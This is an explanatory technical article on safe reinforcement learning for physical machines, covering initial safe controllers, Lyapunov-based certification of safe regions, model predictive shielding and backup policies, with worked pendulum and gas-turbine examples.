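# Safe reinforcement learning with an initial safe controller and robust MPC safety filters

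## What makes exploration unsafe, and what must be known beforehand?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to control a system by trying actions and observing the results. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to do this when some actions cause damage. It matters most for physical machines such as robots, aircraft and industrial plants, where a bad trial can break equipment or injure people. Some methods start from an initial safe controller, which is known before learning starts to keep the machine within its limits from some set of starting conditions. Related methods place a safety filter between the agent and the machine. The filter passes each action it can certify as safe and replaces the others. Many such filters rely on model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short way ahead at every step.

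Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the lack of formal safety guarantees, during training and after deployment, a major obstacle to using reinforcement learning where failure has serious consequences. Roboticists often avoid part of the problem by training in simulation, as Mestres and colleagues did before running the trained policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. But a simulator never matches the machine exactly. Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy transferred this way has no reliable guarantee, because the transfer ignores the mismatch. To correct the mismatch, an agent has to learn on the machine itself.

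### Learning on a physical system

A pendulum with a motor at its pivot illustrates the basic terms. Its *state* x is its angle and angular velocity, and its *input* u is the motor's torque. The *dynamics* give the next state from the current state and input, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). A *policy* π assigns an input to each state, u = π(x); control engineers call it a controller. A *cost* c(x, u) scores each step, for instance by the distance from the upright position, and the agent looks for the policy with the lowest total Σ γᵗ c(x(t), u(t)). The discount factor γ, just below 1, gives later costs less weight. Many authors maximise a reward instead, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. *Constraints* are limits on states and inputs, such as a maximum angle.

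Nothing in this basic scheme makes the agent respect the constraints while it learns. The designer can attach a huge penalty to a crash, but the agent discovers that penalty by crashing. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) argues that without some prior knowledge of the task, an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state as undesirable. One common exploration rule takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. The paper warns that such a rule may lead to constant crashes when the task is to hover a helicopter.

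### States that are already lost

The damage from a bad action may appear only much later. Gross, Maywald and colleagues, in *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller*, worked with a real pendulum of 0.676 kg whose centre of mass lies 0.45 m from the pivot. With θ measured from upright, its motion follows

ml²·θ̈ = mgl·sin θ − b·θ̇ + u,

where b is a small damping constant. Gravity pulls hardest when the arm is horizontal, with about 2.98 Nm. The experimenters capped the motor at half of that, about 1.49 Nm.

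Suppose the pendulum must stay within 45° of upright and is at rest at 35°. Gravity pulls it down with 2.98 × sin 35° ≈ 1.71 Nm, and the motor can resist with only 1.49 Nm, so the pendulum will fall whatever the controller does. It still stays within the angle limit for roughly another 0.4 seconds, or about twenty steps for a controller that acts fifty times a second. The two torques are equal at 30°. Speed can also make a fall unavoidable. If the pendulum swings through upright at more than about 2.4 radians per second, full braking torque cannot stop it before 30°, ignoring damping.

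Almost every step of that fall would pass a check of the next state alone. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) make this objection to an earlier safety layer that blocked actions with immediate bad consequences but ignored long-term ones.

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues at Siemens call a transition *fatal* if its reward falls below a set threshold. A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs. It is *critical* if some policy can still guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. All other states are *safe*. Their test problem was a simplified gas turbine in which more fuel gives more power but also increases a damaging vibration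 called humming. Fuel f ranges from 0 to 1 and changes by at most 0.05 per step. Humming h follows h(t+1) = max(2·f(t+1)·h(t), f(t+1)/5), so it grows whenever fuel is above one half.

When fuel is 0.9 and humming is 2, failure is already unavoidable, even though the reward is about 3.1, more than twice the long-run average of the best policy. Even if the operator cuts fuel as fast as the system allows, humming still climbs to 3.4, 5.4, 8.2 and 11.4, and on the fourth step the reward drops to about −3.1, well below the fatal threshold of −1.

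Safety therefore has to cover the system's whole future. A *safe set* is a set of states from which a known strategy satisfies the constraints at all later times. Control theory has the related notion of an *invariant set*. A set is invariant under a controller if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside, and *control invariant* if at each of its states some input keeps the system inside. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes the ideal safe set, which is the largest control-invariant set within the constraints under worst-case disturbances, and the controller that keeps the system there. Zhou and colleagues count systems with more than six state variables as high-dimensional, because traditional methods for finding such sets become computationally difficult beyond that size.

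### Controllers that exist before learning

Engineers can usually build a feedback controller that works near one operating point. It measures the state at every step and computes the input from that measurement, so it corrects errors as they arise. The textbook method is the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR). It replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation (for the pendulum, sin θ ≈ θ near upright), sets a cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu that penalises deviation and effort, and solves an equation for the best gain matrix K. The controller is then u = −Kx.

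LQR does not account for torque limits, and its linear approximation fails far from upright. It therefore works only from a *region of attraction*, the states from which the controller brings the system back to its target. When Gross and colleagues estimated this region from the linear model and the torque limit alone, the estimate included states from which the simulated pendulum fell. After they added a heuristic bound on the angle, every state in the estimated region proved recoverable, both in simulation and in 570 runs on the hardware. A region of attraction is also a safe set if it lies within the constraints and trajectories never leave it. Otherwise, a trajectory can overshoot a constraint on its way back to the target. Lyapunov functions, which take their lowest value at the target and decrease along trajectories, are the usual tool for proving such properties.

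At each step, MPC uses a model to plan a finite sequence of inputs that satisfies the constraints, applies the first input, then measures the new state and plans again. A pendulum plan could satisfy every limit for its full length but end at 35° with no guarantee of staying within the limits afterward. Designers therefore require each plan to end in a *terminal safe set*, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. *Robust* MPC also requires the plan to satisfy the constraints for every disturbance or model error within an assumed bound.

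### What the agent cannot learn safely for itself

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) states that safe learning is in general impossible without further assumptions, so an agent cannot start with no knowledge and rely on caution alone. If the dynamics may be discontinuous, a slight change of policy can produce drastically different behaviour, however cautious the agent is. The agent must also judge states it has never visited, which it can do only if data from one state carry information about others.

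The assumptions that researchers make come in a few usual forms, and most methods combine them.

- **A rough model.** Koller and colleagues write the dynamics as f = h + g, where h is a known model, perhaps from textbook physics, and g is an unknown error for the agent to learn.
- **Smoothness.** A function is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance between two points. With L = 2, a measurement taken 0.1 units away pins down the unknown value to within 0.2.
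- **An error bound.** The engineer may assume a fixed limit on disturbances, or use a statistical model that gives its own uncertainty at each point.
- **A controller that is safe in some region.** Without one the agent has no safe way to collect its first data.

The statistical model is often a *Gaussian process*, which predicts an unknown function together with its uncertainty. The user chooses a covariance function k(z, z′) that expresses how strongly values at two points z and z′ should resemble each other; here a point is a state and an input taken together. Given measurements y of the model error at n points, with noise variance λ², the prediction at a new point z is

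μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ y,

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ k(z),

where K holds the covariances among the measured points, k(z) those between z and the measured points, and I is the identity matrix. Near the data σ is small. Far from the data it returns to its initial value, so the model reports ignorance where it has seen nothing.

A safety proof needs a *calibrated* model, one for which |g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β·σ(z) holds with probability at least 1 − δ throughout operation. Koller and colleagues note that this cannot be guaranteed for an arbitrary g. The known formulas for β require an upper bound B on the complexity of g, as measured by the chosen covariance function, and the engineer has to supply B before learning starts. Using a Gaussian process thus replaces a direct bound on the model error with a less visible assumption about what kind of function the error is.

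The initial safe controller may come from several sources. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest designing it with the rough model h, since most models are accurate near the operating point and less accurate away from it, but they stress that such a controller is not safe elsewhere. Hans and colleagues observe that plants often already have a basic controller. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses conservative policies obtained from recorded data or simulators. Koller and colleagues require only that the controller keep the system within its constraints forever once the state enters a given safe region. It need not perform the task well, and the agent can use it to gather data even while the model is badly wrong.

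### Four meanings of "safe"

Papers that promise safety may promise quite different things.

| Meaning | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The constraints hold at every step for every disturbance within an assumed bound | Violations when a disturbance exceeds the bound |
| Joint probability | P(constraints hold at all steps) ≥ 1 − δ | A violation in up to a fraction δ of runs |
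| Per-step probability | P(constraints hold at step t) ≥ 1 − δ, for each t | A violation in almost every long run |
| Expected cost | E[total safety cost] ≤ d | Rare runs with very large cost |

A high probability of safety at each step can still leave a low joint probability of safety over a whole run. If each step is safe with probability 99% and the steps are independent, the chance that 1,000 steps are all safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. At fifty steps a second, 1,000 steps last twenty seconds. For a 99% chance of getting through them all, the failure probability per step could be only about one in 100,000. Real steps are rarely independent. Without independence, the joint probability could be as high as 99%, if all the failures fall in the same runs, or as low as zero. Koller and colleagues therefore define safety jointly, over the whole time of operation. *Safe exploration of nonlinear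 dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), which introduced a predictive safety filter for reinforcement learning, uses the same kind of definition.

Much of reinforcement learning uses the expected-cost meaning of safety, partly for convenience. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an expected-cost constraint has the same mathematical structure as the ordinary objective, so existing algorithms extend to it easily. But a limit on expected cost doesn't control how violations are spread across runs. If each violation has a cost of 1, a policy that commits one violation in every run has the same expected cost as a policy that commits a hundred violations in one run out of a hundred and none in the others. In a small simulated problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the best policy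 under a hard limit of 5 units of damage incurred exactly 5 in every episode, whereas under a limit on expected damage, the damage varied widely from one episode to the next.

A strict enough budget gives joint safety. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so an expected count of 0.01 guarantees at most a 1% chance of violation. A budget of 5 gives no such guarantee. Mestres and colleagues stress that the two formulations are not equivalent, even where one implies the other.

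The phrase "with high probability" can refer to different events. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy executed during learning meets its expected-cost limit. This probability is over the randomness in learning and model sampling. According to the paper, a single trajectory may still exceed the limit.

Robust safety is the strongest guarantee as long as the assumed bound holds, because it involves no probability. A larger bound is more likely to hold, but it makes the controller reject some safe inputs, which is known as conservatism.

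### Where the idea came from

The practice of guarding an untrusted controller with a trusted one predates its use in reinforcement learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described the Simplex architecture, designed to let factories and defence systems upgrade control software while it was running. They divided the states of a plant into operational, hazardous and mishap states, and had a separate safety unit run a trusted controller and handle all of the new software's communication with the outside. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members inserted arbitrary bugs into the control program, and these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

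Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". Even if nobody can tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, it is safe to execute if the resulting state stays within the range that the simple controller can stabilise. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's stability envelope. A learning agent fits the role of the complex controller well because its behaviour is hard to verify and constantly changes.

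Hans and colleagues brought a similar division into reinforcement learning. They paired a *safety function*, which estimates the lowest reward that would follow an action, with a *backup policy* that leads the system back to known safe states. The agent explored outwards from a safe start, level by level. On the simulated turbine, it caused no fatal transitions and collected enough data to recover the optimal policy. But with a backup policy learned from only 324 recorded transitions, it rejected actions needlessly early and explored a smaller area. The safety function was itself estimated from data, and Hans and colleagues left the analysis of its errors open.

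Gillula and Tomlin replaced that estimate with *reachability analysis*, which works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which a worst-case disturbance could force the system into them. Wabersich and Zeilinger credit Gillula and Tomlin's 2011 work with the concept of a safety framework, which combines a safe set computed from a model with a safe policy that can override the learner. In *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, Gillula (2013) applied the method to a simulated pendulum and to a real quadrotor that had to keep a ground vehicle in view while learning how the vehicle moved. Fixed worst-case bounds can make the safe set needlessly small, so in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) estimated the disturbances during flight and recomputed the set periodically.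 Learning on the hardware, their quadrotor found an altitude controller that outperformed the one they had tuned by hand.

García and Fernández's algorithm explores without a model of the dynamics. It first imitates a safe but mediocre baseline controller by storing state-action pairs, then adds small random noise to the stored actions to find better ones. A state counts as known if it lies within a set distance of a stored one. In an unknown state, the baseline controller takes over until the system returns to a known state. The size of the noise determines the risk. They tested the method on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and a business simulation. The baseline's actions are expected to be safer than random ones, but the method does not guarantee that the system will avoid damage.

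Their algorithm uses the baseline controller in two ways, and later methods divide the same way. As a *starting point*, the controller supplies the first data and an initial policy for the agent to improve. Its mediocre performance stops mattering once the agent has a better policy that is also safe. As a *fallback*, the controller remains available throughout learning for when the agent's choice cannot be trusted. In this role, the region in which the controller is safe matters much more than its performance, because the agent may go only where it can still get back to that region.

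## How can a learner enlarge the region where its controller is safe?

A controller designed from a rough model usually works in a region too small for the task. To extend the region, a learner needs to know how the system behaves outside it, but it can safely collect data only inside. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues presented an algorithm that uses data from inside the region to prove that a slightly larger region is safe, collects data there, and repeats. The initial safe controller supplies the first region. After that, the learner's latest policy acts as the fallback whenever an experiment might leave the safe region.

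In this method, a state is safe if the current policy can bring the system from that state back to the target, x = 0. This definition doesn't include explicit limits, such as a maximum angle, but an engineer can add them by keeping the certified region within them as it grows, because trajectories never leave the regions that the algorithm certifies.

### The assumptions

The dynamics are again f = h + g, a known model plus an unknown error. The system is deterministic and only the measurements contain noise, so the theory does not cover a machine disturbed by random gusts at every step. Both h and g must be Lipschitz continuous. Every policy the learner may choose must also be Lipschitz continuous, with constant L_π, which rules out policies that jump between control inputs but still allows many neural networks.

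The statistical model must be calibrated. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound ‖f(x, u) − μₙ(x, u)‖ ≤ βₙ·σₙ(x, u) holds simultaneously for all states x, all inputs u and every number n of measurements. Here μₙ predicts the whole next state, and the norm is the sum of the absolute errors in the state variables.

The learner also needs a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Its *level set* V(c) contains all states with v(x) ≤ c. If the policy lowers v in one step from every state in V(c) except the target, a trajectory that starts in V(c) can never leave, because v would have to rise above c. A standard theorem of control theory shows that the trajectory also converges to the target, so V(c) is a region of attraction. The learner can therefore verify a region of attraction by checking single steps instead of infinitely long trajectories.

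The last assumption is an initial policy π₀ that stabilises the system in some small set around the target.

Finding a good v is often hard. For mechanical systems the total energy is a natural candidate. In their experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the value function J(x), the total future cost from x under a policy. Without discounting, J(x) equals the cost r(x) of the current step plus the value of the next state, so

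J(next state) = J(x) − r(x).

If r is positive away from the target, J falls at every step, as a Lyapunov function must. (The paper prints this inequality reversed, which would mean that v never falls.) With a discount factor γ, the next value is (J(x) − r(x))/γ, which is lower than J(x) only where r(x) > (1 − γ)·J(x). For γ = 0.99, r(x) must exceed 1% of J(x). A discounted value function is therefore only a candidate Lyapunov function. The algorithm tests the decrease directly, so a candidate that falls too slowly gives a smaller region, not a false certificate.

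### Bounding v at the next state

The learner does not know f, so it cannot compute v at the next state. But if v has Lipschitz constant L_v, an error in the predicted state changes v by at most L_v times that error:

|v(f(x, u)) − v(μ(x, u))| ≤ L_v·‖f(x, u) − μ(x, u)‖ ≤ L_v·β·σ(x, u).

The true value therefore lies in the interval v(μ(x, u)) ± L_v·β·σ(x, u). The learner intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones, so the upper end of the intersection, Uₙ(x, u), never rises as data arrive. A state and input that pass a test requiring Uₙ to be below a fixed threshold will therefore still pass it later. The policy π certainly lowers v at x if Uₙ(x, π(x)) < v(x).

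As an example, take a system with one state variable and v(x) = |x|, so that L_v = 1. (This v has a kink at zero, which does not matter here.) Under the current policy the model predicts a next state of 0.6x, with an error bound of 0.5x². The bound grows with distance from the target because the model is best there. The learner can certify a decrease if

0.6|x| + 0.5x² < |x|, that is, if |x| < 0.8.

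At x = 1 the predicted next state is 0.6, well inside the region, but the true next state could be as large as 1.1, so the test fails. Once new data have halved the error bound to 0.25x², the largest possible next state from x = 1 is 0.85, and the limit on |x| rises from 0.8 to 1.6. The policy is the same as before, and the region grew only because the error bound shrank.

The halving has to come from measurements at |x| < 0.8, the only place where the learner may go. These can improve the model at 1.5 only if the behaviour at nearby states is related. Suppose the learner measures just inside 0.8 on both sides of the target and finds the prediction exactly right, and that the model error can change by at most 1 per unit of x. At a state x beyond 0.8, the error is then at most x − 0.8, and the test passes as long as 0.6x + (x − 0.8) < x, or x < 1.33. If a measurement just inside 1.33 also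 matches the prediction, the limit moves to 2.22. If the error could change by 4 per unit, the first measurement would move the limit only to 0.89. With no bound on the change, the limit would not move.

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove in general that once a learner has found the largest safe region its model can certify, the region can grow only if data from inside it also reduce the model's uncertainty outside it. This requires some form of continuity.

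### From grid points to all states

The decrease must hold at every state in the level set, but a computer cannot test infinitely many states. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore test only the points of a grid, spaced so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, and make the test strict enough to cover the states between grid points too.

The extra margin follows from the Lipschitz constants. Between a state and its nearest grid point, v changes by at most L_v·τ. The policy's input changes by at most L_π·τ, so state and input together change by at most (1 + L_π)·τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and v at the next state by at most L_v times that. Adding the two effects on v gives the margin

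m = (L_v·L_f·(1 + L_π) + L_v)·τ.

If Uₙ(x, π(x)) < v(x) − m at every grid point in V(c), then v decreases everywhere in V(c), with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin m is larger for a policy that reacts sharply to small changes in state, so such a policy needs a finer grid.

In the example above, a margin of 0.03 shrinks the passing range from |x| < 0.8 to about 0.08 < |x| < 0.72. With a margin above 0.08, no state passes. The gap around zero appears with any grid, because v(x) is smaller than m close to the target and v cannot fall below zero. In the theory, the states of the initial safe set count as having passed from the start, which covers this gap, provided that the policy applies the same inputs there as the initial policy π₀.

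For a fixed policy, the learner finds the certified region by raising c until some grid point in V(c) fails the test. A single failure stops the growth in every direction. If the one-dimensional system passed the test down to x = −2 but only up to x = 0.8, the certified region would be |x| < 0.8, since the level sets of |x| are symmetric. The choice of v therefore limits the shape of the region as well as its size.

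Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, had already combined a Gaussian process with this kind of grid test for a fixed controller. They worked in continuous time, where the test is whether the rate of change of v is negative, and always took the next measurement at the most uncertain state in the region. Because a fixed controller has a fixed region of attraction, they could use the data only to estimate the region's size. The 2017 algorithm also changes the policy, which can enlarge the true region, and chooses which input to try.

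### The learning loop

In its theoretical form, the 2017 algorithm repeats five steps.

1. **Update the policy.** Among all allowed policies, find the one whose certified level set is largest.
2. **Recompute the region.** Set cₙ to the largest level at which every grid point in V(cₙ) passes the decrease test under the new policy πₙ.
3. **List the safe experiments.** Collect the pairs of a state x in V(cₙ) and an input u for which Uₙ(x, u) ≤ cₙ.
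4. **Choose the most informative one.** Take the pair with the widest interval for v at the next state, and measure what the system does.
5. **Update the model** with the measurement.

The condition in step 3 is weaker than the decrease test. The policy has to lower v at every step, but an experiment may raise it, as long as the next state is certain to stay in the region. In the one-dimensional example with the limit at 0.8, suppose the system is at 0.3 and some input has a predicted outcome of 0.5 with an error of at most 0.2. The next state could be as far out as 0.7, which is farther from the target than the current state. The experiment is still safe, because πₙ can bring the system back from anywhere below 0.8. The learner can therefore try inputs that its policy would never choose, to find out whether a different policy would do better.

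The learner can also explore safely over a longer run by following any exploration strategy and switching to πₙ whenever the next input might take the state out of V(cₙ).

### What the theorems guarantee

The first part of the main theorem guarantees safety jointly over the whole of learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified region V(cₙ) lies inside the true region of attraction of πₙ, and every experiment the algorithm allows leads to a state from which πₙ can recover. An experiment can fail only if the model's error bounds do not hold, in which case the theorem gives no protection.

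A method that never left the initial region would also satisfy this, so the second part concerns exploration. It compares the learner with an imaginary oracle that starts from the same initial set and may visit only states it can prove safe. Wherever the oracle is allowed to experiment, it knows v at the next state to within ε, and it always picks the best allowed policy. It extends this knowledge to other states using the same Lipschitz constants as the learner. After a finite number n* of measurements, the learner has certified every experiment that the oracle would certify. The learner never certifies more than an oracle with perfect accuracy (ε = 0) could.

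The proof rests on the learner's habit of measuring where it is most uncertain. As long as the set of safe experiments does not grow, repeated measurements shrink even the widest interval in it. The width falls below ε after N further measurements, where N satisfies

N/(β²·Γ) ≥ C·q·L_v²/ε².

Here q is the number of state variables and C is a constant that depends on the noise. The *information capacity* Γ is the most information that the measurements taken so far could have provided about the dynamics. (The printed theorem has L_v² in the denominator, but the proof has it in the numerator, which makes sense because a steeper v magnifies errors.) At that point the learner has as much information as the oracle about every experiment in its set, so if it can't certify a new one, the oracle couldn't either. The set can grow only finitely many times because the grid contains finitely many states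 and, for this proof, finitely many inputs.

The formula also shows how expensive caution is. Demanding ten times the accuracy takes at least a hundred times as many measurements, and the worst-case total grows with the number of state-input pairs on the grid. There is a further condition on the model. The theory sets

βₙ = B + 4λ·√(Γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where B bounds the complexity of g and λ is the noise level, so β² grows along with Γ. The proof gives a finite n* only if the product β²·Γ grows more slowly than the number of measurements. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that Γ alone does so for common covariance functions, which is a weaker statement. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, make the growth of the product an explicit assumption in a later method.

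A learner that matches the oracle may still miss some safe states. The oracle uses the same v, grid and Lipschitz constants, so neither can certify a region that requires a different Lyapunov function. Yang and colleagues cite the 2017 algorithm as representative of methods that are not known to reach the largest possible region. They define that region by constraints alone, whether or not the system returns to a target.

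Their own algorithm alternates between two calculations. It computes the largest region that is safe under every system the model still allows, then uses data from that region to rule out as many of those systems as continuity permits. They prove that each round can only enlarge the region and reduce the uncertainty, and that both converge to an equilibrium where neither can improve the other. On classic control tasks, the algorithm reached this equilibrium within a few rounds without violating a constraint. The exact version of the second calculation is equivalent to an NP-hard problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm, so the experiments used an approximation.

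### The simulated pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to hold it up beyond a certain angle. They deliberately used a wrong prior model, which was linear, assumed too low a mass and left out friction. These errors do not move the upright balance point, because gravity exerts no torque there and the pendulum is not moving. A controller designed from the wrong model could therefore still stabilise the pendulum close to upright. But the model underestimated the pull of gravity, so the controller pushed too weakly, performed poorly and had a small region of attraction.

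A Gaussian process learned the model error. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and v was the value function for a quadratic cost. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger than at the start and lay inside the true region of attraction, which the experimenters could compute because they knew the simulator's equations. The new policy controlled the pendulum far better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

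The experiment shows that a policy as complicated as a neural network can improve under a stability test, even from a bad model. However, the experiment was small, with two state variables and no hardware, and it used a slightly different algorithm from the one in the theorems.

### Where practice departs from the theory

Step 1 of the loop requires finding the best policy out of infinitely many, which is intractable, and it considers only the size of the region, not the cost of controlling the system. In practice, the learner adjusts the network by gradient descent on a sum over the grid. The sum combines the estimated future cost with a penalty, Uₙ(x, π(x)) − v(x) + m, which is positive wherever the policy fails the decrease test. The penalty does not force every state to pass, so the learner then computes the certified region for the resulting policy. If the region has shrunk, the learner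 can return to the previous policy. The safety argument still holds, because the learner collects data only inside a certified region. But exploration is no longer guaranteed, because gradient descent may miss the policy that would have allowed the region to grow.

Choosing experiments is also simpler, because the learner can consider a random sample of states and inputs instead of the full set, and it tries only inputs close to those of its current policy. Gradient descent changes the policy a little at a time, so data about very different inputs would rarely help extend the region.

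The confidence factor βₙ matters more for safety. Berkenkamp and colleagues found its theoretical value conservative and fixed it at 2 to learn faster. They acknowledge that the decrease then holds with high probability at each state separately, but no longer at all states jointly. For a normal distribution, two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases at a single point. A certificate for a level set depends on every grid point inside it, possibly thousands, and one overoptimistic bound is enough to make it wrong. Errors at neighbouring points are strongly correlated, so the true risk is much lower than if they were independent, but the theorem no longer bounds it. The absence of falls is therefore evidence about this pendulum and this model, and does not confirm the 1 − δ guarantee.

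The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 points along each axis, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 grid points, a cart with a pole on top (four variables) needs 100 million, and a system with six variables needs a trillion. The distance τ adds up the deviations along all axes, so keeping the same margin in more dimensions also requires finer spacing on each axis. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest a grid that is fine only where necessary. They also point out that the calculation does not have to run in real time, because the system can safely keep using any certified policy while the next one is being computed.

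### Does the learner need resets?

Step 4 selects a state and an input, but the system must first reach that state. The policy πₙ doesn't help, because it drives the system towards the target, while the most informative states often lie near the edge of the region. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that their selection rule implicitly assumes the learner can reach any state in V(cₙ), and that unreachable states limit any safe exploration in practice.

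Later work from the same research group at ETH Zurich treats this as a serious weakness. *ActSafe* (2024), by As, Sukhija and colleagues, objects that the 2017 algorithm does not apply to ordinary online learning because it needs a generative simulator, a system that one can query at any chosen state and input. ActSafe's own method learns over repeated episodes. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, which proposes a method that falls back on a conservative policy, describes the same requirement as a manual reset of the system at every time step. With a laboratory pendulum, someone would have to set the arm to the chosen angle and speed before each measurement.

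The objection holds for the exploration theorem, whose proof requires a measurement at exactly the most uncertain pair, but it does not affect the safety theorem. A learner that starts near the target, explores from wherever it is and switches to πₙ near the edge stays safe without any reset, though it may never visit the states where measurements would enlarge the region.

Several later methods keep the requirement but state it explicitly. The algorithm of Yang and colleagues assumes that each run can start from any state but cannot be stopped early to avoid a violation. The method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) learns when a reset is possible. It starts from as little as one control strategy known to be safe and expands outwards. For each new candidate, it estimates the probability of staying safe and the probability of ending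 in a state from which a reset is possible, and it runs the candidate only if cautious estimates of both are high enough. The need for resets is more restrictive for some machines than for others. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that operators can usually reset a drone or a driving robot during training, but can often reset a batch chemical reactor only early on, before irreversible reactions occur.

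Prajapat and colleagues' agent learns without resets. Because it does not know the dynamics exactly, it cannot steer exactly to a chosen state. Instead, it plans a trajectory that is safe under every model still consistent with the data and that passes through an uncertain state under at least one of them. The agent measures the uncertain state if the real system follows the plan, and otherwise learns from the deviation where the model was wrong. They prove that each plan yields at least one informative measurement and that the agent learns the dynamics to a chosen tolerance in finite time, though noise limits how small that tolerance can be. The agent cannot discover safe policies that it could reach only through unsafe ones.

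Every plan made by a robust MPC safety filter must be able to end in a known safe set. This requirement replaces a safety certificate checked on a grid of states. Koller and colleagues had earlier made the same change by having the learner plan a way back to the safe set at every step.

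## Can a learner switch to the safe controller when danger nears?

Berkenkamp and colleagues' learner has to test a grid of states to find where it must hand over to its certified policy. Other methods avoid the grid by testing only what would happen after the next input. The learner acts freely unless the test fails, in which case a controller supplied in advance takes over.

### Simulating the way back

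Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, described such a test for systems with exactly known dynamics and no noise. Model predictive shielding pairs an arbitrary learned policy with a *backup policy*, which can keep the system within its constraints forever from any state in a known invariant set. At every step, the method does the following:

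1. Simulate the learning input for one step.
2. Simulate the backup policy from the resulting state for up to N steps.
3. Apply the learning input if the simulated trajectory reaches the invariant set without breaking a constraint. Otherwise apply the backup policy's input.

A state from which the backup policy succeeds in this simulation is *recoverable*.

In the earlier pendulum example from Gross and colleagues, the pendulum has to stay within 45° of upright. Suppose it is at 20° and swinging outward at 0.7 radians per second when the learner proposes switching the motor off for 0.02 seconds. This would bring the pendulum to about 21° and 0.85 radians per second. That is well inside the angle limit, but even full braking torque could no longer stop the pendulum before 30°, where gravity overpowers the motor. The simulation ends in a fall, so the method rejects the input. If the backup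 policy brakes immediately instead, the pendulum stops at about 26° and can return to upright.

The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts in a recoverable state. If the learning input passes the test, the next state is recoverable by definition. If the input fails, the backup policy takes one step along a trajectory that leads to the invariant set, so the next state is also recoverable. The test simulates only one trajectory, so its computation time grows in proportion to N. If the computer runs out of time, it can safely treat the state as unrecoverable.

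The learner regains control as soon as it proposes an input that passes the safety check. In Bastani's example of a running robot, the backup policy may slow the robot briefly without stopping it.

The backup policy has two parts. An LQR controller holds the system near a position where it can rest. To find the invariant set, Bastani takes the LQR's future cost V(x) = xᵀPx and looks for the largest ε such that the constraints hold and V does not rise wherever V(x) ≤ ε. For polynomial dynamics, a computer can prove this without a grid by writing the relevant expressions as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Further away, a *recovery policy* is meant to drive the system into the invariant set. An engineer can train it by reinforcement learning without proving anything about it, because the simulation checks it every time and a poor recovery policy only makes the method reject more inputs.

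Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9°) of upright. The learned policy had trained on runs of 200 steps. At that length it was safe even without the shield, and adding the shield reduced the distance travelled. Over 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded policy visited were safe, while the shielded policy stayed safe throughout. Without the recovery policy, the shield was equally safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the invariant set.

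Bastani finished training the policy before attaching the shield, so the experiment demonstrates safe deployment, not safe learning. However, the proof assumes nothing about the learned policy, so it also applies while that policy is still changing. The proof does assume exact dynamics. For the cart, Bastani computed the invariant set from a polynomial approximation of the dynamics and acknowledged that the formal guarantee no longer holds when such an approximation is used.

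### Training a better backup policy

A state counts as unrecoverable if the backup policy cannot keep the system safe from there, even if another policy could. Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train an additional backup policy while the learner explores. Their algorithm, RLBUS (reinforcement learning backup shield), starts with several hand-designed controllers, each with its own small invariant set, called a backup set. The additional policy is a neural network that learns to reach these sets from farther away. The learner may visit any state from which at least one backup policy reaches a backup set within a fixed time without breaking a constraint.

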